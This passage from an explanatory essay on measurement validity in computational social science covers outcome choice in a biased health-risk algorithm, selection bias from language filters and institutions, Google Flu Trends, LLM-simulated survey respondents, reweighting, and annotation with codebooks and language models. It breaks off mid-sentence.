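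Choosing a new outcome to predict required knowledge of health care rather than technical skill. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer said that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Comparing accuracy could not settle the choice, since each of the three retrained models was best at predicting its own outcome. The case for predicting avoidable costs or chronic conditions came from knowing that the programmes help people manage long-term illness and avoid crises, but do not generally reduce total costs. A racial gap in spending was to be expected because research on access to care had documented lower spending on equally sick Black patients for at least two decades.

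This supports the weak claim that technical solutions have limits. Whether the missing knowledge was social theory is less clear, because much of it was about medicine and how the programmes operate, which counts as social theory only under a definition as broad as Radford and Joseph's. Predicting cost was also a defensible choice. Saving money is one of the programmes' aims, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An insurer setting next year's budget should predict cost.

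The new outcomes have weaknesses too. A chronic condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, so patients who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Using these outcomes also assumes that extra nursing helps the sickest patients most, which is untested and may be false.

### Have health risk tools changed since?

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, and reported that Optum was working with the researchers to correct it. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, New York regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. There appears to be no public confirmation that Optum changed the outcome in the product it sells.

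Other developers have responded in different ways. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman tested two of its own risk models for Medicare patients and reported no bias under the study's definition, which is that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score. In Canada, *A study protocol for a predictive model* describes a tool that predicts avoidable hospitalisations, meaning hospital stays that good primary care could have prevented. This outcome is closer to unmet need than total cost is, but the tool is for planning services across a population, not for choosing individual patients.

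Cost is still a common outcome. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically rank patients by predicted cost or predicted emergency and hospital visits. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) finds that researchers often treat spending or service use as a proxy for health.

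Sheth and colleagues also tested ranking patients by predicted benefit instead of risk. Some clinics in Washington State continued to rank high-risk patients by their chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how far the programme was expected to reduce those visits. When applied to the same patients, the two methods agreed on only 20% of the top third. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses and problems such as a refused prescription. Over four months, the clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, from a base of 188.

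There are reasons to be cautious about such a large effect. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only 31% of the patients took part, and visits among them fell by 208 per 1,000 patient-months, which would reduce the overall rate by about 64. The margins of error are wide enough to account for the difference, but something else may have changed at those clinics.

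### Party identification or issue positions

Radford and Joseph use partisanship to illustrate the choice of outcome. Suppose a team wants to infer from tweets whether people are Democrats or Republicans. It could label people by their positions on issues such as public health care, or by whose side they take in political arguments. According to partisan identity theory, people belong to a party because they identify with its members rather than because they agree with its policies. Radford and Joseph therefore recommend looking at whose side people take. For example, Donald Trump supported public health care and criticised the war in Iraq during his campaign. A model trained on issue positions might class him as a moderate, but Radford and Joseph regard him as a populist Republican.

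The two outcomes can agree in one period but not in another. Liberal and conservative views have lined up with the two American parties only recently. In research that Radford and Joseph cite, speeches in Congress could be told apart by partisan ideology only from about 1980. Measures also change meaning between countries. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation in which joining a party meant roughly the same thing in four countries but something different in the United States, so the researchers counted work on election campaigns for the American cases instead.

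This case is weaker evidence than the health algorithm case, because Radford and Joseph do not compare models trained on the two outcomes. It also depends on one theory of partisanship, and someone who sees a party as a coalition around policies could defend using issue positions. Under either theory, anyone forecasting support for a health bill should use issue positions. A team that wants to measure party identification could find people whose issue positions conflict with their party loyalties, ask them which party they identify with, and check which outcome matches their answers.

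### When AI makes measures cheap

Language models can now turn newspaper articles, interviews or historical records into variables at very low cost. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that this changes what makes measurement hard. Economists used to struggle to find any measure that covered enough cases. Now they can produce many plausible measures of the same concept, and these may support different conclusions.

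Construct validity is whether a definition captures the intended concept, while observational validity is whether a procedure correctly applies the definition it was given. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to draft several definitions of "economic policy uncertainty" and then to classify a million articles under each. Comparing the model's labels with those of careful human readers tests observational validity. The labels could match under every definition, and the researcher would still have to decide which definition best captures the concept.

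For that choice, Dell and Rambachan return to an approach that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. The researcher writes down what theory implies about the construct: what it should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. The researcher then rules out candidate measures that don't fit. AI makes this easier too, because it can also measure the related variables. But the method depends on the quality of the theory, since a measure that doesn't behave as expected may be sound and the theory wrong.

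Dell and Rambachan hold that AI cannot tell a researcher which definition answers the research question. That may underrate capable models, which could produce a definition and an argument for it. But any such argument, whether from a person or a model, would still have to draw on theory and the purpose of the study.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examine a popular shortcut. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts have similar numbers. Researchers often take the distance between two embeddings as a measure of something social, such as how novel a scientific paper is compared with earlier work. Even in the ideal case, where one part of the embedding, $c$, contains only the ideas and the rest, $z$, contains topic, style and length, the squared distance between texts $i$ and $j$ is

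$$\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2 = \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2 + \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose a novelty score adds up all the ways a paper differs from earlier work. A routine paper in an unfamiliar subfield might differ by 1 in ideas and 9 in everything else, for a score of 10. An original paper on a familiar topic might differ by 4 in ideas and 1 in everything else, for a score of 5, so the routine paper would rank as more novel even though its ideas are less new. In a review of publications from 2021 to 2025, Li and colleagues found researchers using nearly identical similarity measures for different constructs, some of them contradictory.

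They recommend defining the construct first, listing what else might affect the score, and collecting texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They also propose a correction in which a language model rewrites each text to remove its claims of novelty while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. This should cancel out the effect of topic if the language model can tell a new idea from a new subject, which researchers would also need to validate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same kinds of validity to the language models that researchers use to judge other systems' output.

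## Selecting data and judging to whom the results apply

Even a well-chosen outcome is recorded only for some people, places and periods. All the patients in the health-cost study, for example, had insurance, so its figures do not cover people without it. Teams often choose their data at the start of a project and ask whether the results generalise at the end, but both steps depend on which people, places and times the data can represent.

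A simple formula shows why collecting more data of the same kind does not answer it. Let $Y$ be the quantity of interest, such as support for a tax, and let $S$ be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The average in the data differs from the average in the population by

$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{P(S=1)}$$

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to be in the data. Suppose half of a city's residents use a social media platform, and 60% of users and 40% of non-users support the tax. True support is 50%, but the platform average is 60%. The number of posts does not appear in the formula, so collecting a million posts instead of a thousand makes the estimate of 60% more precise but does not bring it closer to 50%.

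Filters and institutions create such gaps by determining who is in the data. Platforms also change how people behave, and the meaning of a recorded behaviour can change over time.

### Exclusion by a language filter

Researchers who study American opinion on Twitter often begin by discarding all non-English tweets. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) tested how this step affects tweets in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many African Americans and some other people speak.

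Twitter does not record its users' race, so the researchers matched tweets from 2013 to the small census areas where people had posted them, and trained a model to learn which words went with which neighbourhoods. They then ran langid.py, a popular language identifier, on tweets by users whose language the model associated strongly with African American or White neighbourhoods. Langid.py classified 13.2% of the African American group's tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the White group's. Twitter's own identifier had a similar gap. When the researchers read 300 of the rejected tweets, only three were clearly in another language.

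In a new sample from 2014, langid.py classified as English 80.1% of the messages most typical of African American neighbourhoods and 96.8% of those most typical of White neighbourhoods. A stricter confidence threshold would not reliably have fixed this, since *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that langid.py classified two African American English messages as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

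The table applies the 2014 rates to an invented study of 10,000 English tweets about a policing proposal.

| | African American English | Other English | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets posted | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, opposed to the proposal | 1,600 (80%) | 3,200 (40%) | 4,800 (48.0%) |
| Tweets that pass the filter | 1,602 | 7,744 | 9,346 |
| Of these, opposed to the proposal | 1,282 (80%) | 3,098 (40%) | 4,380 (46.9%) |

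The filter lowers estimated opposition by 1.1 percentage points, however many tweets are collected. That error is small for an overall estimate, but the filter matters more in a study of African American English itself, which would lose a fifth of its material. The loss would also be uneven. Blodgett and colleagues found that rejections rose steadily as a message's language became more typical of African American neighbourhoods.

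They also fixed the problem by letting their own model overrule langid.py when it rejected a message whose words looked like those of American English speakers. Recognition rose to 99.5% for the African American group and 99.9% for the White group, but the fix depended on census data and on knowing which groups to compare. Radford and Joseph argue that researchers could have anticipated the problem from sociolinguistic theory, since langid.py relies on short sequences of letters, which can differ between dialects.

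Developers now use similar filters to help select the web text on which they train language models. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. They also examined 12 open collections of training text. In all but one, which was restricted to educational material, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents appeared to be in African American English.

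Those percentages are rough. Deas and colleagues ran the classifier from the 2016 study on a text collection called C4 and asked three native speakers to check samples of the results. Even where the classifier's confidence was at least 90%, the speakers found features of African American English in only 23% of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. In the filtered version of C4, about half of the texts that did have such features did not seem to be written by a native speaker, and some came from corporate social media accounts. Relaxing the filters would therefore add documents but might not represent speakers of African American English any better.

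Recent tests of finished models have found a different problem. The models accept the text as English but treat it differently.

- Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models hold a prejudice against speakers of the dialect. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the result, the models were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative when only the dialect implied it.
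- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models preferred to continue a text in standard English even when the text so far was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were the strongest trigger. Adjusting the models' internal activations helped about twice as much as the best alternative.
- In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the false positive rate of an emotion detector called SpanEmo was 25% on texts with few dialect features and 60% on texts with many. The best-performing models in that study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English, and joy less often.
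- Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with interviews and tweets by native speakers, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans.

A researcher who uses such a model to measure opinion may keep every tweet and still misrepresent the people who wrote them. Counting discarded tweets would not reveal this error.

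### Outcomes recorded only for people whom an institution selected

A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to, and a benefits office finds errors only in the files it checks. Amsterdam faced this last limit when it trained a welfare model on its past investigations.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 benefit claimants, and 10% of the files in each district contain an error. Inspectors check 4,000 files at random in the north and 500 in the south, and find 400 and 50 errors. If the team counts every unchecked file as correct, the model will learn that the error rate is 4% in the north and 0.5% in the south, an eightfold difference, when the true rates are equal. Another ten years of records collected the same way would preserve the ratio. The model would also do well on held-out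 data, because the same inspection pattern produced those records.

Training on just the checked files would give the right answer here, 10% in both districts, but only because the inspectors chose files at random. Real inspectors look for suspicious files, so the error rate among the files they check depends on their skill and prejudices as well as on the claimants. That rate cannot safely be applied to claimants whose files they did not check.

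Radford and Joseph make a related point about predicting who will return to prison, an outcome that depends on how police and courts work as well as on whether someone commits another crime. They cite the sociologist David Sudnow, who described how prosecutors handle familiar kinds of cases and defendants by routine, which affects plea deals and jail time. Two people who commit the same crime can therefore end up with different criminal records.

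The most direct remedy is to check some cases at random, including cases that look safe. A benefits office can do this, though it takes staff time. Random checks also guard against inspectors repeatedly returning to the same places because of a model's predictions. A court can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers have to rely on differences between judges or on assumptions about the people judges detained.

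### Platforms as stand-ins for society

Radford and Joseph return to Tufekci's objection that researchers use Twitter as a model organism for society, the way biologists use fruit flies to learn about other animals. Twitter's rules, users and social customs differ from those of Facebook or WhatsApp, so a pattern on one platform may not exist on the others.

They use two social theories to explain which differences matter. Homophily probably operates on every platform, but the kind of similarity that connects people varies. They say people follow friends, colleagues and public figures on Twitter and keep up with family on Facebook. Erving Goffman's theory of self-presentation adds that people behave differently in front of different audiences, so the same woman might argue about taxes on one platform and post only wedding photographs on the other.

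Data from a platform can mislead researchers even if its users match the whole population in age, race and politics, because an archive of every post would still only show how people behave in front of the platform's audience. Companies also influence behaviour by recommending searches and posts, and political campaigns try to make their candidates trend because they know journalists are watching.

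Radford and Joseph do not measure the size of these differences, which will not matter for some questions. A team can measure them by comparing the same people's posts on two platforms, or their posts with their survey answers. Platform data can also be useful without being representative if a trustworthy outside measure exists. *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics* (2020) acknowledges that its Google data may represent only the interests of Google users, but searches can still rise and fall with the flu.

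### Change over time: Google Flu Trends

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers on the share of patients with flu-like symptoms. It publishes the first figures six days after the week ends and revises them as late reports arrive. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from Google searches without the delay.

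Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by coincidence or because, like flu, they peaked in winter. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball for this reason. In a test on 2007–08 data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. However, *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) points out that correlation ignores constant errors. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

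The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and placed the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google revised the model in 2009, 2013 and 2014, and ended the service in 2015.

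One explanation is that news coverage of the flu led healthy people to search for it. That could explain overestimates during one bad winter, but hardly two years of them. Google was also changing its search engine, and announced 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

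Under either explanation, a given number of searches no longer indicated the same amount of illness. Adding searches from earlier years would only have given a more precise estimate of a relationship that no longer held.

#### Comparison with last week's official figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the CDC's latest weekly report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. That comparison used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. When the researchers repeated it with the CDC's initial figures, the rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 percentage points compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

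Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, asked whether search data were useful alongside official reports. They trained a model to correct each Google estimate using CDC figures and Google estimates from recent weeks. The table compares average squared errors for estimates one week ahead of the latest official report.

| Method | 2010–11, 2011–12, 2013–14 and 2014–15 | 2012–13 |
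|---|---|---|
| Forecast from official reports alone | 0.301 | 0.431 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.382 | 5.753 |
| Google Flu Trends after correction | 0.215 | 0.617 |

The correction removed most of the 2012–13 error. The corrected estimates were still worse that season than a forecast from official reports alone, but they were better across the other four seasons combined. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding Google Flu Trends to a regularly updated model of past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used.

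Katsikopoulos and colleagues see their result as a case for simple rules. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, replies that the rule won because it adapts. Suppose the flu level varies randomly around a fixed average with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average then jumps by $\delta$. A model that keeps predicting the old average has an expected squared error of $\delta^2 + \sigma^2$ every week until somebody refits it. The rule, which predicts last week's figure, misses the jump only once. After that, its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, because both weeks contain random variation. The rule is then more accurate than the model if the jump is larger than the usual variation ($\delta > \sigma$), and less accurate if it is smaller.

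Castle adds that last week's figure is a poor forecast when an epidemic is growing exponentially, and that a complex model could adapt too. The success of the corrected estimates supports this view.

Google Flu Trends only partly supports the claim that such problems need social theory. Theory helps to explain why the searches changed, but regular correction against official figures removed most of the error without any explanation. That correction depended on a new official measurement every week, and many of the things researchers infer from online behaviour have no comparable measurement. The search data can also be unstable. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) reports that Google Trends, the public source of search statistics, gave varying figures for the same terms when the researchers downloaded them on 25 days in one month.

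### Survey respondents simulated by language models

Researchers who cannot afford or reach enough participants can now simulate responses with a language model. They describe a respondent, perhaps a 70-year-old woman with no degree, add a survey question or an experimental scenario, and record the model's answer. A more detailed version, called a digital twin, uses a real person's interview or earlier survey answers. Some people wrote more of the model's training text than others, so it is again unclear whom the answers represent.

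*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests so far. Several results are impressive. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced the participants' answers to a major American social survey 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulations would match 68%. Toubia and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 88%, for digital twins in behavioural economics experiments.

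The largest test, by Cui and colleagues in 2025, covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in the original human studies. A researcher without human data could not tell these false findings from the real ones. For studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%.

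The models also misrepresent differences between people. Several studies found less variation among simulated answers than among real ones. When Wang and colleagues asked models to answer as members of a demographic group, the answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. Simulating more respondents would repeat these errors.

A model can even be right on average and wrong about a group difference. Suppose supporters of one party donate $20 on average and supporters of another donate $30, but the model predicts $18 and $32. If the parties are the same size, its overall average of $25 is exactly right, yet it puts the difference at $14 instead of $10. Hullman and colleagues give the general formula. If $Z$ marks group membership and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error, the estimated difference is off by

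$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

which in this example is $4. A high average accuracy does not rule out such errors.

Simulations are still worth using because they are cheap and almost instantaneous. Researchers can use them to find confusing questions or to choose among many experiments before recruiting anyone. Human studies have faults too, since many are small and many well-known findings have failed to replicate. But simulations are less reliable for the small effects that social scientists often study. In one set of experiments, simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

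Researchers can also combine simulated answers with human ones. Suppose 500 people answer a survey and 52% support a policy. A model predicts 60% support among the same 500 people and 58% among 50,000 other profiles from the same population. The 500 therefore look about 2 points more supportive than the population, by chance, and the simplest correction lowers the estimate from 52% to 50%. The general formula for this method, called prediction-powered inference, is

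$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{people}} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{same people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{other profiles}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human answer, $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction, and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the predictions get. In the example $\lambda$ is 1, and the researcher sets it close to 0 if the predictions turn out to be uninformative. The model's systematic error affects both prediction averages, so it cancels out.

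The gains in precision have been modest. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. Better models may increase the gain, but people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

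Some researchers hope to use simulations for small minorities and other groups who are hard to survey. Errors are hardest to detect for these groups, because there are few real answers to compare with the simulated ones. The combined method does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the human sample comes from the same population as the simulated profiles, or that the researcher has valid weights to correct for the difference.

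### What reweighting and domain adaptation can correct

Reweighting gives more weight to people from under-represented groups and less to people from over-represented groups. In the Twitter example, each surviving tweet in African American English would count 1.25 times (1/0.801) and each other surviving tweet 1.03 times (1/0.968). This would bring estimated opposition from 46.9% back to the true 48.0%.

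This works because the example assumed that, within each group, the opinion in a tweet did not affect whether the filter rejected it. Suppose instead that 95% of the 398 rejected tweets in African American English opposed the proposal, while 80% of all the group's tweets still did. About 76% of the group's surviving tweets would then oppose it, and the weighted estimate would be 47.3%. A researcher could not detect the remaining error from the surviving tweets.

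In general, reweighting relies on the equation

$$E[Y] = \sum_x P(x)\,E[Y \mid X=x, S=1]$$

where $X$ is the set of characteristics used for weighting and $P(x)$ is the share of the population with characteristics $x$. The shares must be correct, and every group in the population must appear in the data, since no weight can represent a group with no members. Within each group, the people in the data must also have the same average outcome as those who are missing. The researcher needs to know why people are missing to judge whether this last condition is plausible. Age and sex are easy to weight by, but they will not help much if people are missing because they distrust the government.

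It is easier to judge to whom results apply when a survey chooses people at random with known probabilities, although some people will still refuse to answer. Radford and Joseph recommend the Fragile Families data partly because the survey's designers planned whom to include. By contrast, many researchers have used ready-made word representations that Google trained on a collection of news articles it never released, so nobody outside the company can work out whom the collection leaves out.

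Domain adaptation methods adjust a model trained in one setting for use in another. Which method is suitable depends on how the settings differ.

| What differs in the new setting | Usual correction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people or features, $P(X)$ | Weight the training cases to match the new mix | The same features still imply the same outcome |
| How common the outcome is, $P(Y)$ | Adjust the model's base rate | People with the same outcome still have the same features |
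| What the features imply about the outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Retrain or recalibrate with outcomes from the new setting | The new outcomes are accurate and come from the right people |

Google Flu Trends needed the last kind of correction. Weighting its users by age or region would not have helped, because the same searches had come to imply less flu. The same applies when researchers move a model to a platform where people behave differently. When outcomes depend on an institution's choices, weighting works only if the records include everything relevant that the institution considered. A judge, for example, may have reacted to a defendant's manner in court, which no dataset contains.

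Some methods partly protect against a wrong assumption. Hullman and colleagues describe one, by Guerdan and colleagues, that combines a weighting model with a model of the outcome. The method remains valid if either model is correct, but has no guarantee if both are wrong.

Without outcome data, researchers can tell that the mix of features has changed but not whether the features still mean the same thing. The best check is to draw a small random sample from the target population and measure the outcome independently of the model. Researchers who cannot do this can still narrow their claim, for example from "American opinion" to "opinion in the tweets that langid.py recognised as English in 2014".

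## Labelling data with people and with language models

Twitter does not record its users' religion, and a newspaper archive does not mark which articles report a protest. When a dataset lacks a variable like this, someone has to read the material and assign the labels. Students, experts and paid online workers used to do most of this annotation. Many researchers now use a language model instead, which is faster and far cheaper.

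Whether a person or a language model labels the data, the labels depend on how the annotator interprets a word. A codebook is a document that defines each label and explains how to apply it. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that researchers have used to find protests in news reports.

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
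|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting alone | No, needs a large number | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Protesters turn violent | Yes | No | In a "riot" subclass | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | In a subclass | Not recorded |
| Gathering in favour of a policy | Not mentioned | No | Recorded as diplomatic cooperation | Recorded as a rally |

If a crowd of demonstrators smashes shop windows, the event is a protest under two of these codebooks, a riot under CAMEO and not a protest under ACLED. None of the four is more accurate than the others. A researcher who thinks peaceful crowds encourage other people to oppose a government should leave out violent events, but someone studying the demands on police should probably include them.

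### From a definition to a set of labels

The usual procedure has six steps, and most projects go through them more than once.

1. Define the construct in writing, for this study. A dictionary definition is rarely specific enough, because it has to serve every use of the word.
2. Write the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend giving each label a one-sentence definition, notes on what it includes and excludes, an example that fits and an example that does not. In a codebook on violence in Pakistan, for instance, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a single crowd that becomes violent, but students fighting the police are a "violent political demonstration".
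3. Interview trial annotators. In cognitive interviewing, which Radford and Joseph recommend, researchers ask people what they think the construct means and how they would recognise it. They then have them label some test items.
4. Have at least two people label the same items without conferring.
5. Measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce.
6. Discuss the disagreements, revise the codebook and try again on new items.

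CAMEO's codebook took three to six people about six months. Halterman and Keith suggest two signs that a codebook is complete enough to use: it covers every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts using only the codebook agree almost perfectly.

Raw agreement is a poor measure when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 posts as hate speech, and 40 of those posts are the same. They also agree that 840 posts are not hate speech, so they agree on 88% of posts. But two people who each marked 100 posts at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

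$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators and to items that some annotators skipped.

High agreement shows that the labels are reliable, not that they are valid. Annotators who mark every post that contains a slur will agree almost perfectly, but they will also mark posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

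### Why more annotators cannot settle a definition

Machine learning researchers have tried to deal with disagreement by collecting more labels per item, finding better ways to combine them, or keeping the annotators who agree most with the others. These methods work well against careless mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time.

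Taking a majority vote or removing dissenting annotators does not work when annotators disagree about what "hate speech" means. Suppose 60% of potential annotators think a slur is hate speech even when members of the targeted group use it among themselves, and 40% think it is not. A vote of 1,001 people will almost always choose "hate speech", yet two randomly chosen annotators will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The vote shows which reading is more common among the people the team hired. Radford and Joseph cite research in which annotators from different demographic groups labelled hate speech differently, so another pool might vote the other way. Removing the annotators who disagree with the majority would raise measured agreement only by hiding the dispute.

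The team needs a reason to include or exclude such posts, and that reason depends on what the study is about. For example, a study of hostility between groups has grounds to exclude them, but a study of how often children see slurs online does not.

Radford and Joseph's main example is a project by Joseph and colleagues to find mentions of social identities in tweets. Social scientists disagree about what a social identity is, and non-expert annotators gave unreliable labels even after discussing the task. The researchers then adopted a definition from affect control theory, a sociological theory about the shared meanings people attach to identities and behaviour. The definition covers roles in the social structure (such as "teacher"), group memberships ("Democrat") and categories based on a trait ("teenager"). The team reported a significant increase in quality when they used this definition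 and labels from specialists in the theory.

The example supports the use of theory, but it does not isolate the effect of the definition, because the annotators changed at the same time. Specialists might have done better than non-experts under any definition. A cleaner test would randomly split one group of annotators, giving half the old definition and half the new one.

### What language models do with an undefined concept

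Human annotators tend to ask about unclear cases, such as whether a strike counts as a protest, and the researcher then has to decide. A language model will usually return a plausible label for every article, even if the prompt contains only the word "protest". Halterman and Keith call this silent failure.

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, looked for such problems in eight leading journals. They collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 in which researchers prompted language models to measure social concepts. Of the 50 measurement tasks in those papers, 47 were annotation and three were simulations of survey respondents.

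For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers did not define the concept. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive, to be answered with 1 or 0, and left the meaning of "offensive" to the model. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of validity evidence, most often a comparison with existing labels of the same concept.

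Some of those comparisons were weak. One human-labelled sample covered 50 of 68,000 posts. If 2% of the posts belonged to the category of interest, the sample would contain about one of them. For eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts words from fixed lists, but for six of these they had not checked that the tool worked on their material. Missing answers can also distort results. One team discarded the posts that triggered a content filter, which would lower an estimate of hate speech if hateful posts trigger the filter more often than other posts.

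These figures cover only what the papers reported. Some researchers may have defined or checked more, but readers can judge a measure only by what is in the paper. Desai and colleagues also found vague concepts in codebooks for human annotators. They consider the problem worse with language models, because annotators can develop a shared understanding through training and meetings, while nobody can trace how a model interprets a word to any scholarly tradition or group of people.

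### Whether a model follows the codebook

Putting the whole codebook into the prompt does not guarantee that a language model will follow it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested this with small open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they attached each label's name to a different label's definition. A model that followed the definitions would have done just as well as before, but the two models they tested did worse, which means that they relied partly on what the names usually mean. The models also did poorly on a test with an artificial rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant.

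When parts of the Pakistan codebook were removed from the prompt, one model, Mistral-7B, scored higher with the label names alone than with the names and their definitions. Desai and colleagues cite this as evidence that detailed definitions can reduce performance. But the finding comes from only one small model and one codebook, and the model still scored best with the complete codebook, including its clarifications and examples. Even then, its F1 score, averaged across labels, was only 0.53. Training the model on about 21,000 hand-labelled reports raised it to 0.82.

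Current models are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what a researcher would get today. The tests are still useful because a team can run them on any model before relying on it. A definition is worth writing even if including it makes the prompt worse, because the team needs it to judge whether the labels are correct.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found a subtler fault in a recent model. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures, and asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. When the text contradicted the public figure's details, for instance by calling the person a plumber, none of the models used the public figure's details instead. But when the text did not mention an occupation, and the correct label was therefore "cannot determine",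 GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when the same text used an invented name.

Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopaedia would not have exposed the fault. Promising the model a bonus for specific answers made the fault 12.4 points more common. Replacing names with a placeholder removed it, and so did adding a sentence warning that the person might share a name with someone famous, but both changes had drawbacks for labelling gender.

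### How labelling errors change conclusions

Researchers usually label data to answer a further question, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the answer to such a question changes when a language model supplies the labels.

They took 37 annotation tasks from published research, including stance, ideology, hate speech and humour, and had 18 models label the texts using several reasonable prompts for each task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. A machine-labelled result counted as wrong in any of three cases:

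- It showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none (a Type I error).
- It missed a significant difference that the human labels showed (Type II).
- It showed a significant difference in the opposite direction (Type S).

The overall risk is

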